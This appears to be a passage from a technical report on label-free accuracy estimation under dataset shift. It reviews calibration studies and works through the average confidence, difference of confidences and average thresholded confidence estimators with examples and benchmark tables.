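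Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this pattern in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three more models, which date from the early 2020s. They compared these with three older or more conventionally trained models (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet and two natural variants, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet.

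On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 77%, so AC would have underestimated its accuracy by about 9 points even without any shift.

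As the corruption became more severe, the ECE of the three conventional models rose and that of the three newer ones fell. The two groups also parted on ImageNet-V2, where the ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the conventional models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the conventional models' calibration became much worse and the newer models' barely changed. (This last comparison is hard on ResNet, because the images were selected for its mistakes.)

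Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. The conventional models went from overconfident to very overconfident, whereas most of the newer ones went from underconfident to roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. The newer models' falling ECE therefore doesn't mean that shift made their confidence more informative.

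Temperature scaling can make average confidence (AC) a worse estimate of accuracy under shift. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence on source images, and a shift lowers these to 60% and 62%. Without scaling, AC overestimates the target accuracy by only 2 points. A temperature fitted on the source would be below 1, to raise the mean confidence there to about 86%. If it also raised the target mean confidence to 71%, AC would overestimate accuracy by 11 points.

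Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5, and even raised it on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling improved calibration considerably on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. A similar effect might explain the result for advertisement clicks if that network was underconfident on the source data, but Ovadia and colleagues don't say whether it was.

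### Pretraining and fine-tuning

It is unclear whether architecture or training makes the newer models behave differently, but Hekler and colleagues have some evidence that it is training. They fine-tuned several of the models to classify skin lesions, using about 10,000 images in seven classes, and then applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. The older pattern returned for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, with the ECE rising along with the error rate. Because the architectures hadn't changed, Hekler and colleagues suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came mostly from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. This remains a hypothesis, since they didn't vary architecture, pretraining data and training method separately.

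A larger study also suggests that pretraining improves calibration under shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. The shifts included new scanners for mammograms, a different staining protocol for tissue slides, and wildlife cameras in new places. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift, whichever recalibration method was used, and a further test indicated that the advantage came from pretraining rather than from size.

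Their error under shift was lower, but it may still have risen. Averaging three models reduced it further. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that on five of the eight tasks, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on the source. The model with the lowest source ECE may therefore do worse than others on the target.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee good calibration under shift either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite imagery on images with artificial clouds. At the third level of cloud severity, one model had an ECE of 40.0%, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 40.3%. Ensembles only partly reduced the error. The data used to fit the temperature contained no similar clouds, much as the data for Li and Hoiem's classifiers contained no children.

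The evidence on vision-language models is less direct. CLIP, the best known of these, learns to match images with captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, without any training on those classes. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP used this way has an average ECE of 4.4% on ten image datasets, ranging from 1.6% on photographs of everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images. Moving to a new subject therefore does not by itself ruin calibration.

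Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* that fine-tuning can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, particularly on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. They tested five fine-tuning methods on eleven datasets. In such models, calibration on the classes used for tuning is a poor guide to calibration on other classes. But the study tested a change of classes rather than a series of increasingly severe shifts, so it doesn't settle whether CLIP's ECE rises or falls with severity.

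Text classifiers have been studied much less. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) to sort posts into ten newsgroup topics, which it did with 95.5% accuracy. They then gave it posts from ten other topics, for which none of its labels was correct, so a good model would have been very unsure. Of the methods they tested, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about these posts than about familiar ones, and temperature scaling made little difference.

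That shows a failure to lower confidence, but not how ECE changes as a shift grows. The experiment with Yahoo questions in the previous section used a language model, so it is closer to current practice, but the grouping loss measured there can occur whether ECE is high or low. It is an open question whether fine-tuned language classifiers follow the pattern of the older image networks or that of ConvNeXt and EVA.

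### Average, spread and direction

The most widely supported claim is that calibration error rises on average as the shift grows, but the rise depends on the model. Ovadia and colleagues found that it rose for all their methods on corrupted images. Li and Hoiem found that it rose in three tasks and barely rose in a fourth. Minderer and colleagues found that it rose more slowly in newer architectures. The exceptions, ConvNeXt, BEiT, EVA and EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, all started out underconfident. Two of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were no longer exceptions when Hekler and colleagues used them on skin images.

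Fewer studies bear on whether the spread grows. One needs many different shifts at the same severity, and studies with a single shift per task can't provide that. Hekler and colleagues did use 19 corruption types at each severity, but their main results are averages over the types. The best evidence is in the box plots of Ovadia and colleagues, which show the range over 16 corruption types at each intensity. The range is much wider at the highest intensity than at the lowest. (The quartiles in the table above don't show this, because they mix all five intensities.)

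Part of the explanation may be that the same severity level doesn't represent the same amount of harm for every type of shift. Level 5 brightening reduces accuracy far less than level 5 noise, so it is unsurprising that it also harms calibration less. Comparing shifts that reduce accuracy by the same amount would be a fairer test of whether calibration itself becomes less predictable. Even so, someone using AC can't tell how large a correction to make just from knowing that the images are badly damaged.

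ECE alone can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Guillory and colleagues compared mean confidence with accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet and found that confidence was higher. The very confident mistakes that Li and Hoiem reported also suggest overconfidence, as do Hekler and colleagues' reliability diagrams for the conventional models. *Beyond Accuracy* found overconfidence under heavy cloud, using a version of ECE that keeps the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

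Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. A model that was calibrated or overconfident on the source then becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one may become better calibrated or, like ConvNeXt, remain underconfident. The evidence supports this claim about the direction of change better than a claim that models end up overconfident or underconfident. Even this weaker claim rests mostly on image data and does not always hold. In the example of groups A and B in the previous section, shift made the model underconfident.

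### Why a rising ECE need not make AC worse

The ECE adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, whereas in AC positive and negative gaps cancel. To see how much the two can differ, suppose a classifier makes every prediction with a confidence of either 90% or 50% and is fully calibrated on the source.

| Shift | Share of predictions with confidence 90% | Accuracy at confidence 90% | Accuracy at confidence 50% | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
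|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Mild | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Severe | 25% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 15% |

The ECE rises from 0% to 15%, yet AC matches the true accuracy exactly throughout. Under the severe shift, the classifier is right equally often at both confidence levels, so confidence no longer indicates which predictions are more likely to be correct. A doctor who used it to decide which images to check would be misled, although AC would still give the correct overall accuracy.

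Suppose instead that the accuracies under the mild shift were 80% and 40%. The ECE would still be 10%, but accuracy would be 60% and AC would be 10 points too high. So with the same ECE, AC can be exactly right or off by the full 10 points. Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel in real models, as they did on the source for the uncalibrated naive Bayes classifier in the previous section.

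Keeping the signs solves this. Without the absolute values, the ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is AC's error on that dataset, so the signed results in *Beyond Accuracy* are more useful here than its ordinary ECE. In that paper, switching to an output layer based on a Gaussian process (a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data) roughly halved the signed error under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. If the signed error is the ECE without the absolute values, AC's error also roughly halved.

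Chance also inflates the ECE, a bias that Minderer and colleagues discuss. A bin's measured accuracy varies around its true accuracy, and the absolute value makes every deviation a positive gap. If 10,000 images, the size of ImageNet-V2, are split equally into 15 bins, each bin holds about 667. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences in a bin are all near 50%, the measured accuracy will differ from 50% by 1.5 points on average. The average difference falls to 0.7 points when the confidences are near 95%.

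A shift that lowers a model's confidence can therefore raise its measured ECE slightly even if its calibration hasn't changed. Using fewer images has the same effect. The effect is far too small to explain an ECE of 18% or 40%, but it could account for part of the smaller changes, such as a rise of 1.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. AC is less affected because chance deviations in different bins largely cancel. With 10,000 images, the overall measured accuracy has a standard deviation of at most half a point.

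## Average confidence and difference of confidences

AC does not account for the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy on the source distribution. Difference of confidences (DoC) uses labelled source data to correct for this gap.

### The two procedures

To compute AC:

1. Run the classifier on the n unlabelled target inputs and apply softmax to get the class probabilities.
2. Take the largest probability for each input, which is its confidence.
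3. Average the n confidences.

AC = M_Q = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ pₖ(xᵢ)

Here pₖ(xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for input xᵢ, and M_Q is the mean confidence on the target.

To compute DoC:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source data that it did not see in training. Measure its accuracy A_P and its mean confidence M_P.
2. Compute the mean confidence on the target, M_Q, as for AC.
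3. Subtract the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy.

DoC = A_P − (M_P − M_Q)

Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as mean confidence does. Temperature scaling, if used, must apply the same temperature to the source and the target.

The name DoC has two meanings. Guillory and colleagues, who proposed DoC, use it for the difference M_P − M_Q and call the estimator above DoC-Feat. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) use DoC for the estimator itself, as this report does.

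### A worked example

Suppose a three-class classifier makes ten predictions on source data, eight of them correct, and ten on unlabelled target data. For the last target input, it gives the classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so its confidence is 0.45.

| | Confidences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.781 |
| Target | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.62, 0.56, 0.54, 0.52, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.654 |

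The AC estimate is the mean confidence on the target, 65.4%. Mean confidence fell by 0.781 − 0.654 = 0.127 from source to target, so the DoC estimate is the source accuracy minus this drop, 0.800 − 0.127 = 0.673, or 67.3%. The DoC estimate is 1.9 points higher because the classifier's mean confidence on the source was 1.9 points below its accuracy.

The target labels determine which estimate is closer. If seven of the ten target predictions are correct, AC is 4.6 points too low and DoC is 2.7 points too low. If six are correct, AC is 5.4 points too high and DoC is 7.3 points too high.

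Ten source labels are far too few in practice. If seven source predictions had been correct instead of eight, DoC would have been 57.3%. For a classifier that is fully calibrated on the source, the correction A_P − M_P has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points with 500 labelled inputs and 0.5 points with 10,000.

Many papers estimate the error rate instead of accuracy. The formula is then

estimated target error = source error + M_P − M_Q

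In the example, the estimated error is 0.200 + 0.781 − 0.654 = 0.327, which agrees with an accuracy of 67.3%. Lu and colleagues have the signs right, but Garg and colleagues swap the two mean confidences in their printed formula. Their version would give an error of 0.073, so a fall in confidence would raise the estimated accuracy to 92.7%. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because their results for DoC are about as close to those for AC as the correct formula implies.

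### What the correction removes

Let g_P = M_P − A_P be the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source, and g_Q = M_Q − A_Q the same gap on the target. By the bias identity, the error of AC is g_Q. The error of DoC is

DoC − A_Q = A_P − M_P + M_Q − A_Q = g_Q − g_P

The error of DoC is the change in the gap between average confidence and accuracy from source to target. If a classifier is overconfident by 8 points on both source and target, AC is 8 points too high and DoC is correct. If its overconfidence grows from 8 points to 20, AC is 20 points too high and DoC is 12 points too high.

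DoC removes only the part of the bias that is already present on the source. In the earlier example of an X-ray classifier used at a hospital with only portable machines, mean confidence equalled accuracy on the source. The correction is therefore zero, and DoC is 15 points too high, just like AC. (The correction from a small labelled target sample, described earlier, has the same form as DoC but measures the gap on the target, where it matters.)

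DoC can also be less accurate than AC. It is more accurate only if g_P has the same sign as g_Q and is less than twice as large in magnitude. For the underconfident model in the previous section (86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence on the source, 62% mean confidence on the target), AC was only 2 points too high. DoC is 86 − (77 − 62) = 71%, which is 11 points too high, the same error AC had after temperature scaling.

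Since shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, g_Q is usually larger than g_P, and DoC will tend to be too high.

DoC equals AC when mean confidence on the source data matches accuracy there, which recalibration can achieve. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) treat temperature scaling and DoC as two ways to make estimated accuracy match measured accuracy on source validation data. Each adjusts a single parameter, which for DoC is a constant added to every confidence.

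The two corrections can still give different estimates on the target. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.99 by 8 points, to 0.91, and a confidence of 0.90 by 15 points, to 0.75. DoC would lower both by the same amount. If a shift moves many predictions from 0.99 to 0.90, temperature scaling lowers the accuracy estimate further than DoC does.

Neither correction distinguishes between classes. Li and colleagues point out that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A correction with one parameter may make these errors cancel only on the source, as in the earlier example of groups A and B.

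### Forerunners

Lu and colleagues trace AC partly to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). That paper used the largest softmax probability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, not to estimate accuracy over a dataset. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

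Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 80%, and that a classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. They therefore warned against reading softmax probabilities directly as confidence, which is what average confidence (AC) does.

In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) used the fall in mean confidence on text before Guillory and colleagues tested it on images. They computed it with and without temperature scaling, then used labelled data from other domains to fit a straight line from it to the fall in accuracy. They tested the method on part-of-speech tagging and on classifying reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from 23 domains (21 kinds of Amazon review, Yelp and IMDB), which gave 506 pairs of source and target.

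On the reviews, the falls in accuracy predicted from confidence were off by an average of 2.9 points without temperature scaling and 2.7 points with it, compared with 5.2 points for always predicting the average fall. Confidence added little on part-of-speech tagging, where accuracy fell much less. The errors there were 0.9 points without temperature scaling, 1.1 with it and 1.1 for always predicting the average fall.

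The best method on the reviews, with an error of 2.2 points, used a second classifier trained to distinguish source texts from target texts using the first network's internal features. But when Elsahar and Gallé put one tag at the start of every source text and another at the start of every target text, its error rose to 4.6 points, slightly worse than always predicting the average fall (4.4). The tags don't indicate whether a review is positive, but they make the two domains very easy to tell apart. The fall in calibrated confidence still had an error of 2.8 points.

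### The ImageNet experiments

Guillory and colleagues tested twelve networks trained on ImageNet. Nine were standard designs: AlexNet, VGG-19, five sizes of ResNet, a ResNeXt and a WideResNet. The other three were trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or both. These methods alter the training images to make a network more robust.

They sorted the target sets into three groups:

- Natural shifts: three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which covers 30 of the ImageNet classes.
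- Synthetic shifts: the 19 types of corruption in ImageNet-C. They used 11 types (noise, weather and digital distortion) to fit regressions and tested on the other eight (mostly blur).
- ImageNet-A, which they kept separate because its images are natural but were chosen to fool a classifier.

Accuracy fell by an average of 87 points on ImageNet-A, compared with the 23 and 33 points already mentioned for natural and synthetic shifts.

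#### Restriction to shared classes

Several of these target sets contain only some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes; ImageNet-R, for example, has 200. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so accuracy on the full source set is the wrong starting point for DoC.

Guillory and colleagues therefore keep only source images from the classes that also occur in the target. For both datasets, they take the largest probability among the shared classes. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0.5 to wolf, 0.3 to dog and 0.2 to cat, and the target contains only dogs and cats. The prediction is then dog, with confidence 0.3. (As written, their formula does not rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.)

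Suppose a model has an accuracy of 75% on all classes and 90% on the shared ones, and its mean confidence on the shared classes falls by 30 points under the shift. The DoC estimate of accuracy is then 90 − 30 = 60%. Starting from 75% would give 45%, because it would count the difference between the two tasks as part of the shift.

The restriction requires knowing which classes can occur in the target. A benchmark's list of classes is public. A hospital may know which diseases it sees, but if some patients have a disease that the model was never trained on, the model misclassifies all of them, and an estimate for the shared classes does not count those errors.

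#### The regression form

The direct form of DoC assumes that accuracy and mean confidence fall by the same amount. The regression form instead learns the relation from examples. For each network, Guillory and colleagues computed M_P − M_Q on a number of labelled shifted sets and fitted a line to the measured falls in accuracy:

estimated accuracy = A_P − [a + b(M_P − M_Q)]

The direct form is the special case a = 0 and b = 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.3, the estimate in the ten-point example is 0.800 − 1.3 × 0.127 = 0.635.

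A slope above 1 helps when confidence falls less than accuracy. If every 10-point fall in accuracy comes with a 6-point fall in mean confidence, the direct form misses 4 of the 10 points, while a slope of 10/6 recovers all 10. The direct form works if the gap between mean confidence and accuracy stays constant, and the regression form also works if the gap grows in proportion to the fall in confidence.

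Fitting the line requires labelled shifted data, but not labels from the target. Corrupting labelled source images provides such data, because the images keep their labels. This approach also assumes that the line holds for the new shift.

#### Results

The regression form competed with several measures of how far the target images are from the source images. All but one use the network's internal features from its last layer but one:

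- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), computed here as the distance between the average source features and the average target features.
- Fréchet distance, which also compares how the features vary and vary together.
- Discriminative distances, for which one trains a linear classifier to tell source from target. The better it does, the further apart the two are. One version uses its AUC and another, the A-proxy, uses its error rate.
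- Rotation prediction, for which one trains a linear classifier to tell by how much an image has been rotated and uses its success on the target as the measure.

The remaining alternative was a difference of entropies, computed from all the output probabilities. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over the networks. All the regressions used the 11 types of corruption.

| Estimator | Natural shifts | Other synthetic shifts | ImageNet-A |
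|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| AC | 9.2 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
| DoC, direct | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| DoC, regression | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |
| MMD | 10.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Rotation prediction | 11.5 | 9.4 | 66.5 |
| Discriminator, AUC | 20.7 | 4.2 | 94.0 |
| Discriminator, A-proxy | 33.5 | 5.2 | 110.9 |

On natural shifts, the regression form reduced error from AC's 9.2 points to 5.0, which is the reported 46% reduction. The direct form, which later papers usually mean by DoC, reduced it by only 22%. Both percentages are slightly uncertain because the paper's supplement gives AC's error as 8.7 points, which would make the reductions 43% and 17%.

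On new types of corruption, most of the distances did about as well as DoC. On natural shifts, all the distances did worse than AC, which needs no regression. DoC still ranked above its competitors on natural shifts when small neural networks replaced the linear regressions.

The regression form improved on AC for every natural target set, roughly halving the error. AC was within 5 points of the true accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and on the easiest version of ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were the hardest sets. Even the regression form had a larger error on them than AC had on the other natural sets. Nearly all the confidence-based estimates were too high.

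The regression form improved the estimates for eleven of the twelve networks, all but the one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. The gain was also smaller for the network trained with AugMix alone. This is probably because these networks had learned to handle synthetic corruptions, so their behaviour on corrupted images did not predict their behaviour under other shifts well. The regression form also made the estimates worse on two of the eight held-out corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur.

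In a separate comparison, a single ResNet-101 with DoC gave better accuracy estimates than an ensemble of five ResNets without it. Applying DoC to the ensemble improved its estimates too, so measuring the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy on the source data is still useful even though ensembles are better calibrated.

#### ImageNet-A

All the estimators failed on ImageNet-A. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average, so it can't have been above 13%, yet AC was nearly 48 points too high. The direct form of DoC was no better, because the gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't predict the gap on photographs chosen for being misclassified. The difference between the errors of AC and DoC implies that the gap on the source averaged only about 0.2 points, so DoC subtracted almost nothing from AC.

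The regression form reduced the error to 38.9 points, and to 29.3 when Guillory and colleagues fitted it on natural shifts instead of corruptions. Even the smaller error is far too large to be useful. The distances did worse than AC in both cases. With the A-proxy, the average error was above 100 points, which is possible only if the fitted line predicted accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

### AC and DoC after temperature scaling

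If DoC's advantage comes from removing the gap on the source, the advantage should shrink once temperature scaling removes most of that gap. Garg and colleagues report results for the direct form of both estimators, before and after scaling. The table gives some of these results as MAE in points. The image classifiers are all DenseNets, and the review classifier is a small language model.

| Target sets | AC | DoC | AC, scaled | DoC, scaled |
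|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 24.6 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 33.5 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Microscope images (WILDS) | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Product reviews (WILDS) | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| New subpopulations (Living-17, from BREEDS) | 35.7 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |

On ImageNet's natural shifts, DoC was 10 points better than AC before temperature scaling and 0.2 points better after it. Temperature scaling alone did better than DoC alone, so changing each confidence by a different amount was more useful than subtracting a constant.

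On the satellite images, however, DoC is still 8 points better after temperature scaling. The AC and DoC estimates differ by exactly the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source data, so scaling must have left a gap of at least 8 points. This is possible because fitting the temperature by negative log-likelihood doesn't force mean confidence to equal accuracy. Subtracting source accuracy from mean source confidence after scaling gives the remaining gap, which DoC corrects.

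Lu and colleagues compared the two after temperature scaling on 17 combinations of dataset and shift. DoC had the lower error in 15, usually by about a point or less. They tied on tissue slides, and on the microscope images DoC was worse, with an error of 8.4 points compared with 5.2 for AC. (The figures for two of the BREEDS datasets are the same for both estimators, which may be a copying error.)

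Neither temperature scaling nor DoC can correct the estimates for new subpopulations. In those rows, the Living-17 estimates were still off by more than 25 points with both corrections. The labelled source data contained none of the new subpopulations, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on that data did not show how the classifier would behave on them.

Some benchmarks report how strongly an estimator correlates with accuracy instead of its error. For one model and one source set, DoC is AC plus a constant, so both have the same correlation with accuracy over any collection of target sets. Deng and colleagues measure this correlation with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit on the estimator explains. They found that DoC did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-C but less well, for some architectures, on photographs of bird species and on 3D-aware image shifts. The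 same must hold for AC.

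## Average thresholded confidence

AC and DoC both average a classifier's confidences. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, instead counts how many predictions pass a confidence threshold. The idea of predicting accuracy from such a count already existed, and Garg and colleagues contributed a rule for choosing the threshold.

### The procedure

To compute ATC:

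1. Run the classifier on labelled source data that it did not see in training. Compute a score for each input and measure the error rate.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source inputs with a score below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target inputs and compute their scores. The estimated accuracy is the share of scores that are at least t.

ATC = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) ≥ t]

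Here s(xᵢ) is the score of target input xᵢ, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score can be confidence or negative entropy, Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer classes. The rule also works with other scores. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies it to a score computed from the combined predictions of two models, and COTT applies a similar threshold to matching costs.

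In the earlier ten-point example, two of the ten source predictions were wrong, so two source confidences must fall below the threshold. The lowest three were 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, so a threshold of 0.58 works. On the target, five confidences (0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.62) are above the threshold and five (0.56, 0.54, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.45) are below it. ATC therefore predicts an accuracy of 50%, compared with 65.4% for AC and 67.3% for DoC. If six of the target predictions are correct, its estimate is 10 percentage points too low.

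A threshold of 0.555 would fit the source equally well, but the target confidence of 0.56 would then exceed it and the estimate would be 60%. With thousands of source inputs, neighbouring scores are usually so close that this choice hardly matters.

ATC uses the source labels only to compute the error rate, so the threshold would have been the same if the two wrong source predictions had been the most confident ones.

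### Ties, saturated confidences and few errors

Sometimes no threshold matches the source error rate. For example, the X-ray classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of source images. No predictions fall below a threshold of 0.8 or less, and all of them fall below a higher one, so the share below the threshold is either 0% or 100%. Since 0% is closer to the 20% error rate, ATC predicts 100% accuracy on every target. AC would predict 80%, which is at least correct on the source.

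Isotonic regression can create smaller groups of ties, because its step function gives the same confidence to every input on a step. Setting the threshold on the scores from before recalibration avoids these ties. Another solution is to count a fixed fraction of the tied inputs as below the threshold. With a fraction of 20%, the X-ray classifier's ATC would be 80%.

Saturated confidences also cause ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit is about 17 above the others. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and 95% of its source confidences round to 1. The threshold that comes closest to matching the 10% error rate has 5% of predictions below it, so ATC overestimates accuracy by 5 points even on the source data. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before applying softmax can break these ties.

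When source errors are rare, the threshold depends on only a few inputs. With 1,000 source inputs and an error rate of 1%, it lies just above the tenth-lowest score. The number of errors has a standard deviation of about 3, so another sample might have put the threshold just above the seventh-lowest or thirteenth-lowest score. Either change would move ATC's estimate on the source by only 0.3 points. But if a shift puts 10% of the target inputs between these two thresholds, their estimates differ by 10 points. With no source errors, any threshold up to the lowest source score fits, including 0, which would give an estimate of 100% on every target.

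Garg and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen with n labelled source inputs estimates accuracy on the source distribution to within 2√(ln(4/δ) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% probability, this bound on sampling error is 13 percentage points with 500 inputs and 3 with 10,000. The bound is a worst case and doesn't cover the target distribution.

### What ATC assumes

ATC is exact if and only if the share of target inputs scoring below the threshold equals the target error rate. The rule for choosing the threshold makes the corresponding quantities equal on the source. Apart from ties, some threshold would also make them equal on any given target, but finding it requires target labels. ATC assumes that the source threshold makes them equal on the target too.

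ATC treats every prediction above the threshold as right and every one below it as wrong. It can therefore make two kinds of mistake, counting wrong predictions as right and right predictions as wrong. Its bias is the difference between them:

bias = P_Q(wrong and above the threshold) − P_Q(right and below the threshold)

The table shows this for 100 predictions from a source and from two possible targets.

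| | Wrong, above | Right, below | Wrong, below | Accuracy | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 8 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 80% |
| Target 1 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 60% |
| Target 2 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 45% | 60% |

ATC's estimate is exact on target 1, although 15 of the 40 predictions below the threshold are correct. The estimate is exact whenever there are as many correct predictions below the threshold as wrong ones above it. On target 2, there are more wrong predictions above the threshold than correct ones below it, so the estimate is 15 percentage points too high.

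A score that separates correct from incorrect predictions well limits ATC's error. If at most 3% of target inputs are misclassified but score above the threshold, and at most 3% are classified correctly but score below it, ATC's estimate is off by at most 3 percentage points. With a score unrelated to correctness, these two groups would still be equal in size on the source, but they would be equal on the target only by chance.

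This condition is different from calibration. ATC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence would change AC but not ATC. A badly calibrated classifier can therefore have an exact ATC. The reverse is also possible, as in this example of a classifier that is fully calibrated on both source and target:

| Confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | Share of source | Share of target |
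|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 20% | 50% |

If a calibrated model has 85% confidence on 80% of source inputs and 60% confidence on the rest, its source accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets its threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the 20% error rate, which puts the threshold between the two confidences. On a target split evenly between the two confidences, accuracy and average confidence (AC) are both 72.5%, but ATC estimates 50%, the share of inputs above the threshold. ATC also underestimated accuracy in Kivimäki and colleagues' simulation with calibrated data.

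*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ATC as relying on a stable relationship between scores and errors. Such stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for ATC to be accurate. In this example, accuracy at each confidence was the same on source and target, but ATC's estimate was still 22.5 points too low. If accuracy on the target had instead fallen to 60% at the higher confidence and 40% at the lower one, overall accuracy would have been 50%. ATC's estimate would then have been exact, and AC's would have been 22.5 points too high.

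In this example, ATC falls more than AC when predictions move from high to low confidence. This is a disadvantage if the classifier stays calibrated. But shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so AC and DoC overestimate accuracy, and ATC's larger fall can bring its estimate closer to the true value.

### The benchmark against AC and DoC

Garg and colleagues tested ATC by keeping each classifier fixed and varying the target set. They used DenseNet and ResNet networks for photographs, satellite images and microscope images, a small language model for text, and a simple fully connected network for handwritten digits. They fitted the temperature on the same source data they used to set the threshold, and averaged the errors over four training runs.

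The table gives the MAE in percentage points. AC and DoC are computed after temperature scaling, and ATC uses negative entropy. DenseNets classify the photographs, satellite images and microscope images. Nonliving-26, like Living-17, comes from BREEDS.

| Target sets | AC | DoC | ATC, unscaled | ATC, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.89 | 6.07 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.21 | 3.87 |
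| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| Microscope images | 4.84 | 5.98 | 4.41 | 4.47 |
| Product reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Online comments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| Handwritten digits | 14.81 | 14.56 | 3.14 | 3.50 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.07 | 10.26 |
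| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 19.08 | 18.26 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 12.97 | 11.39 |

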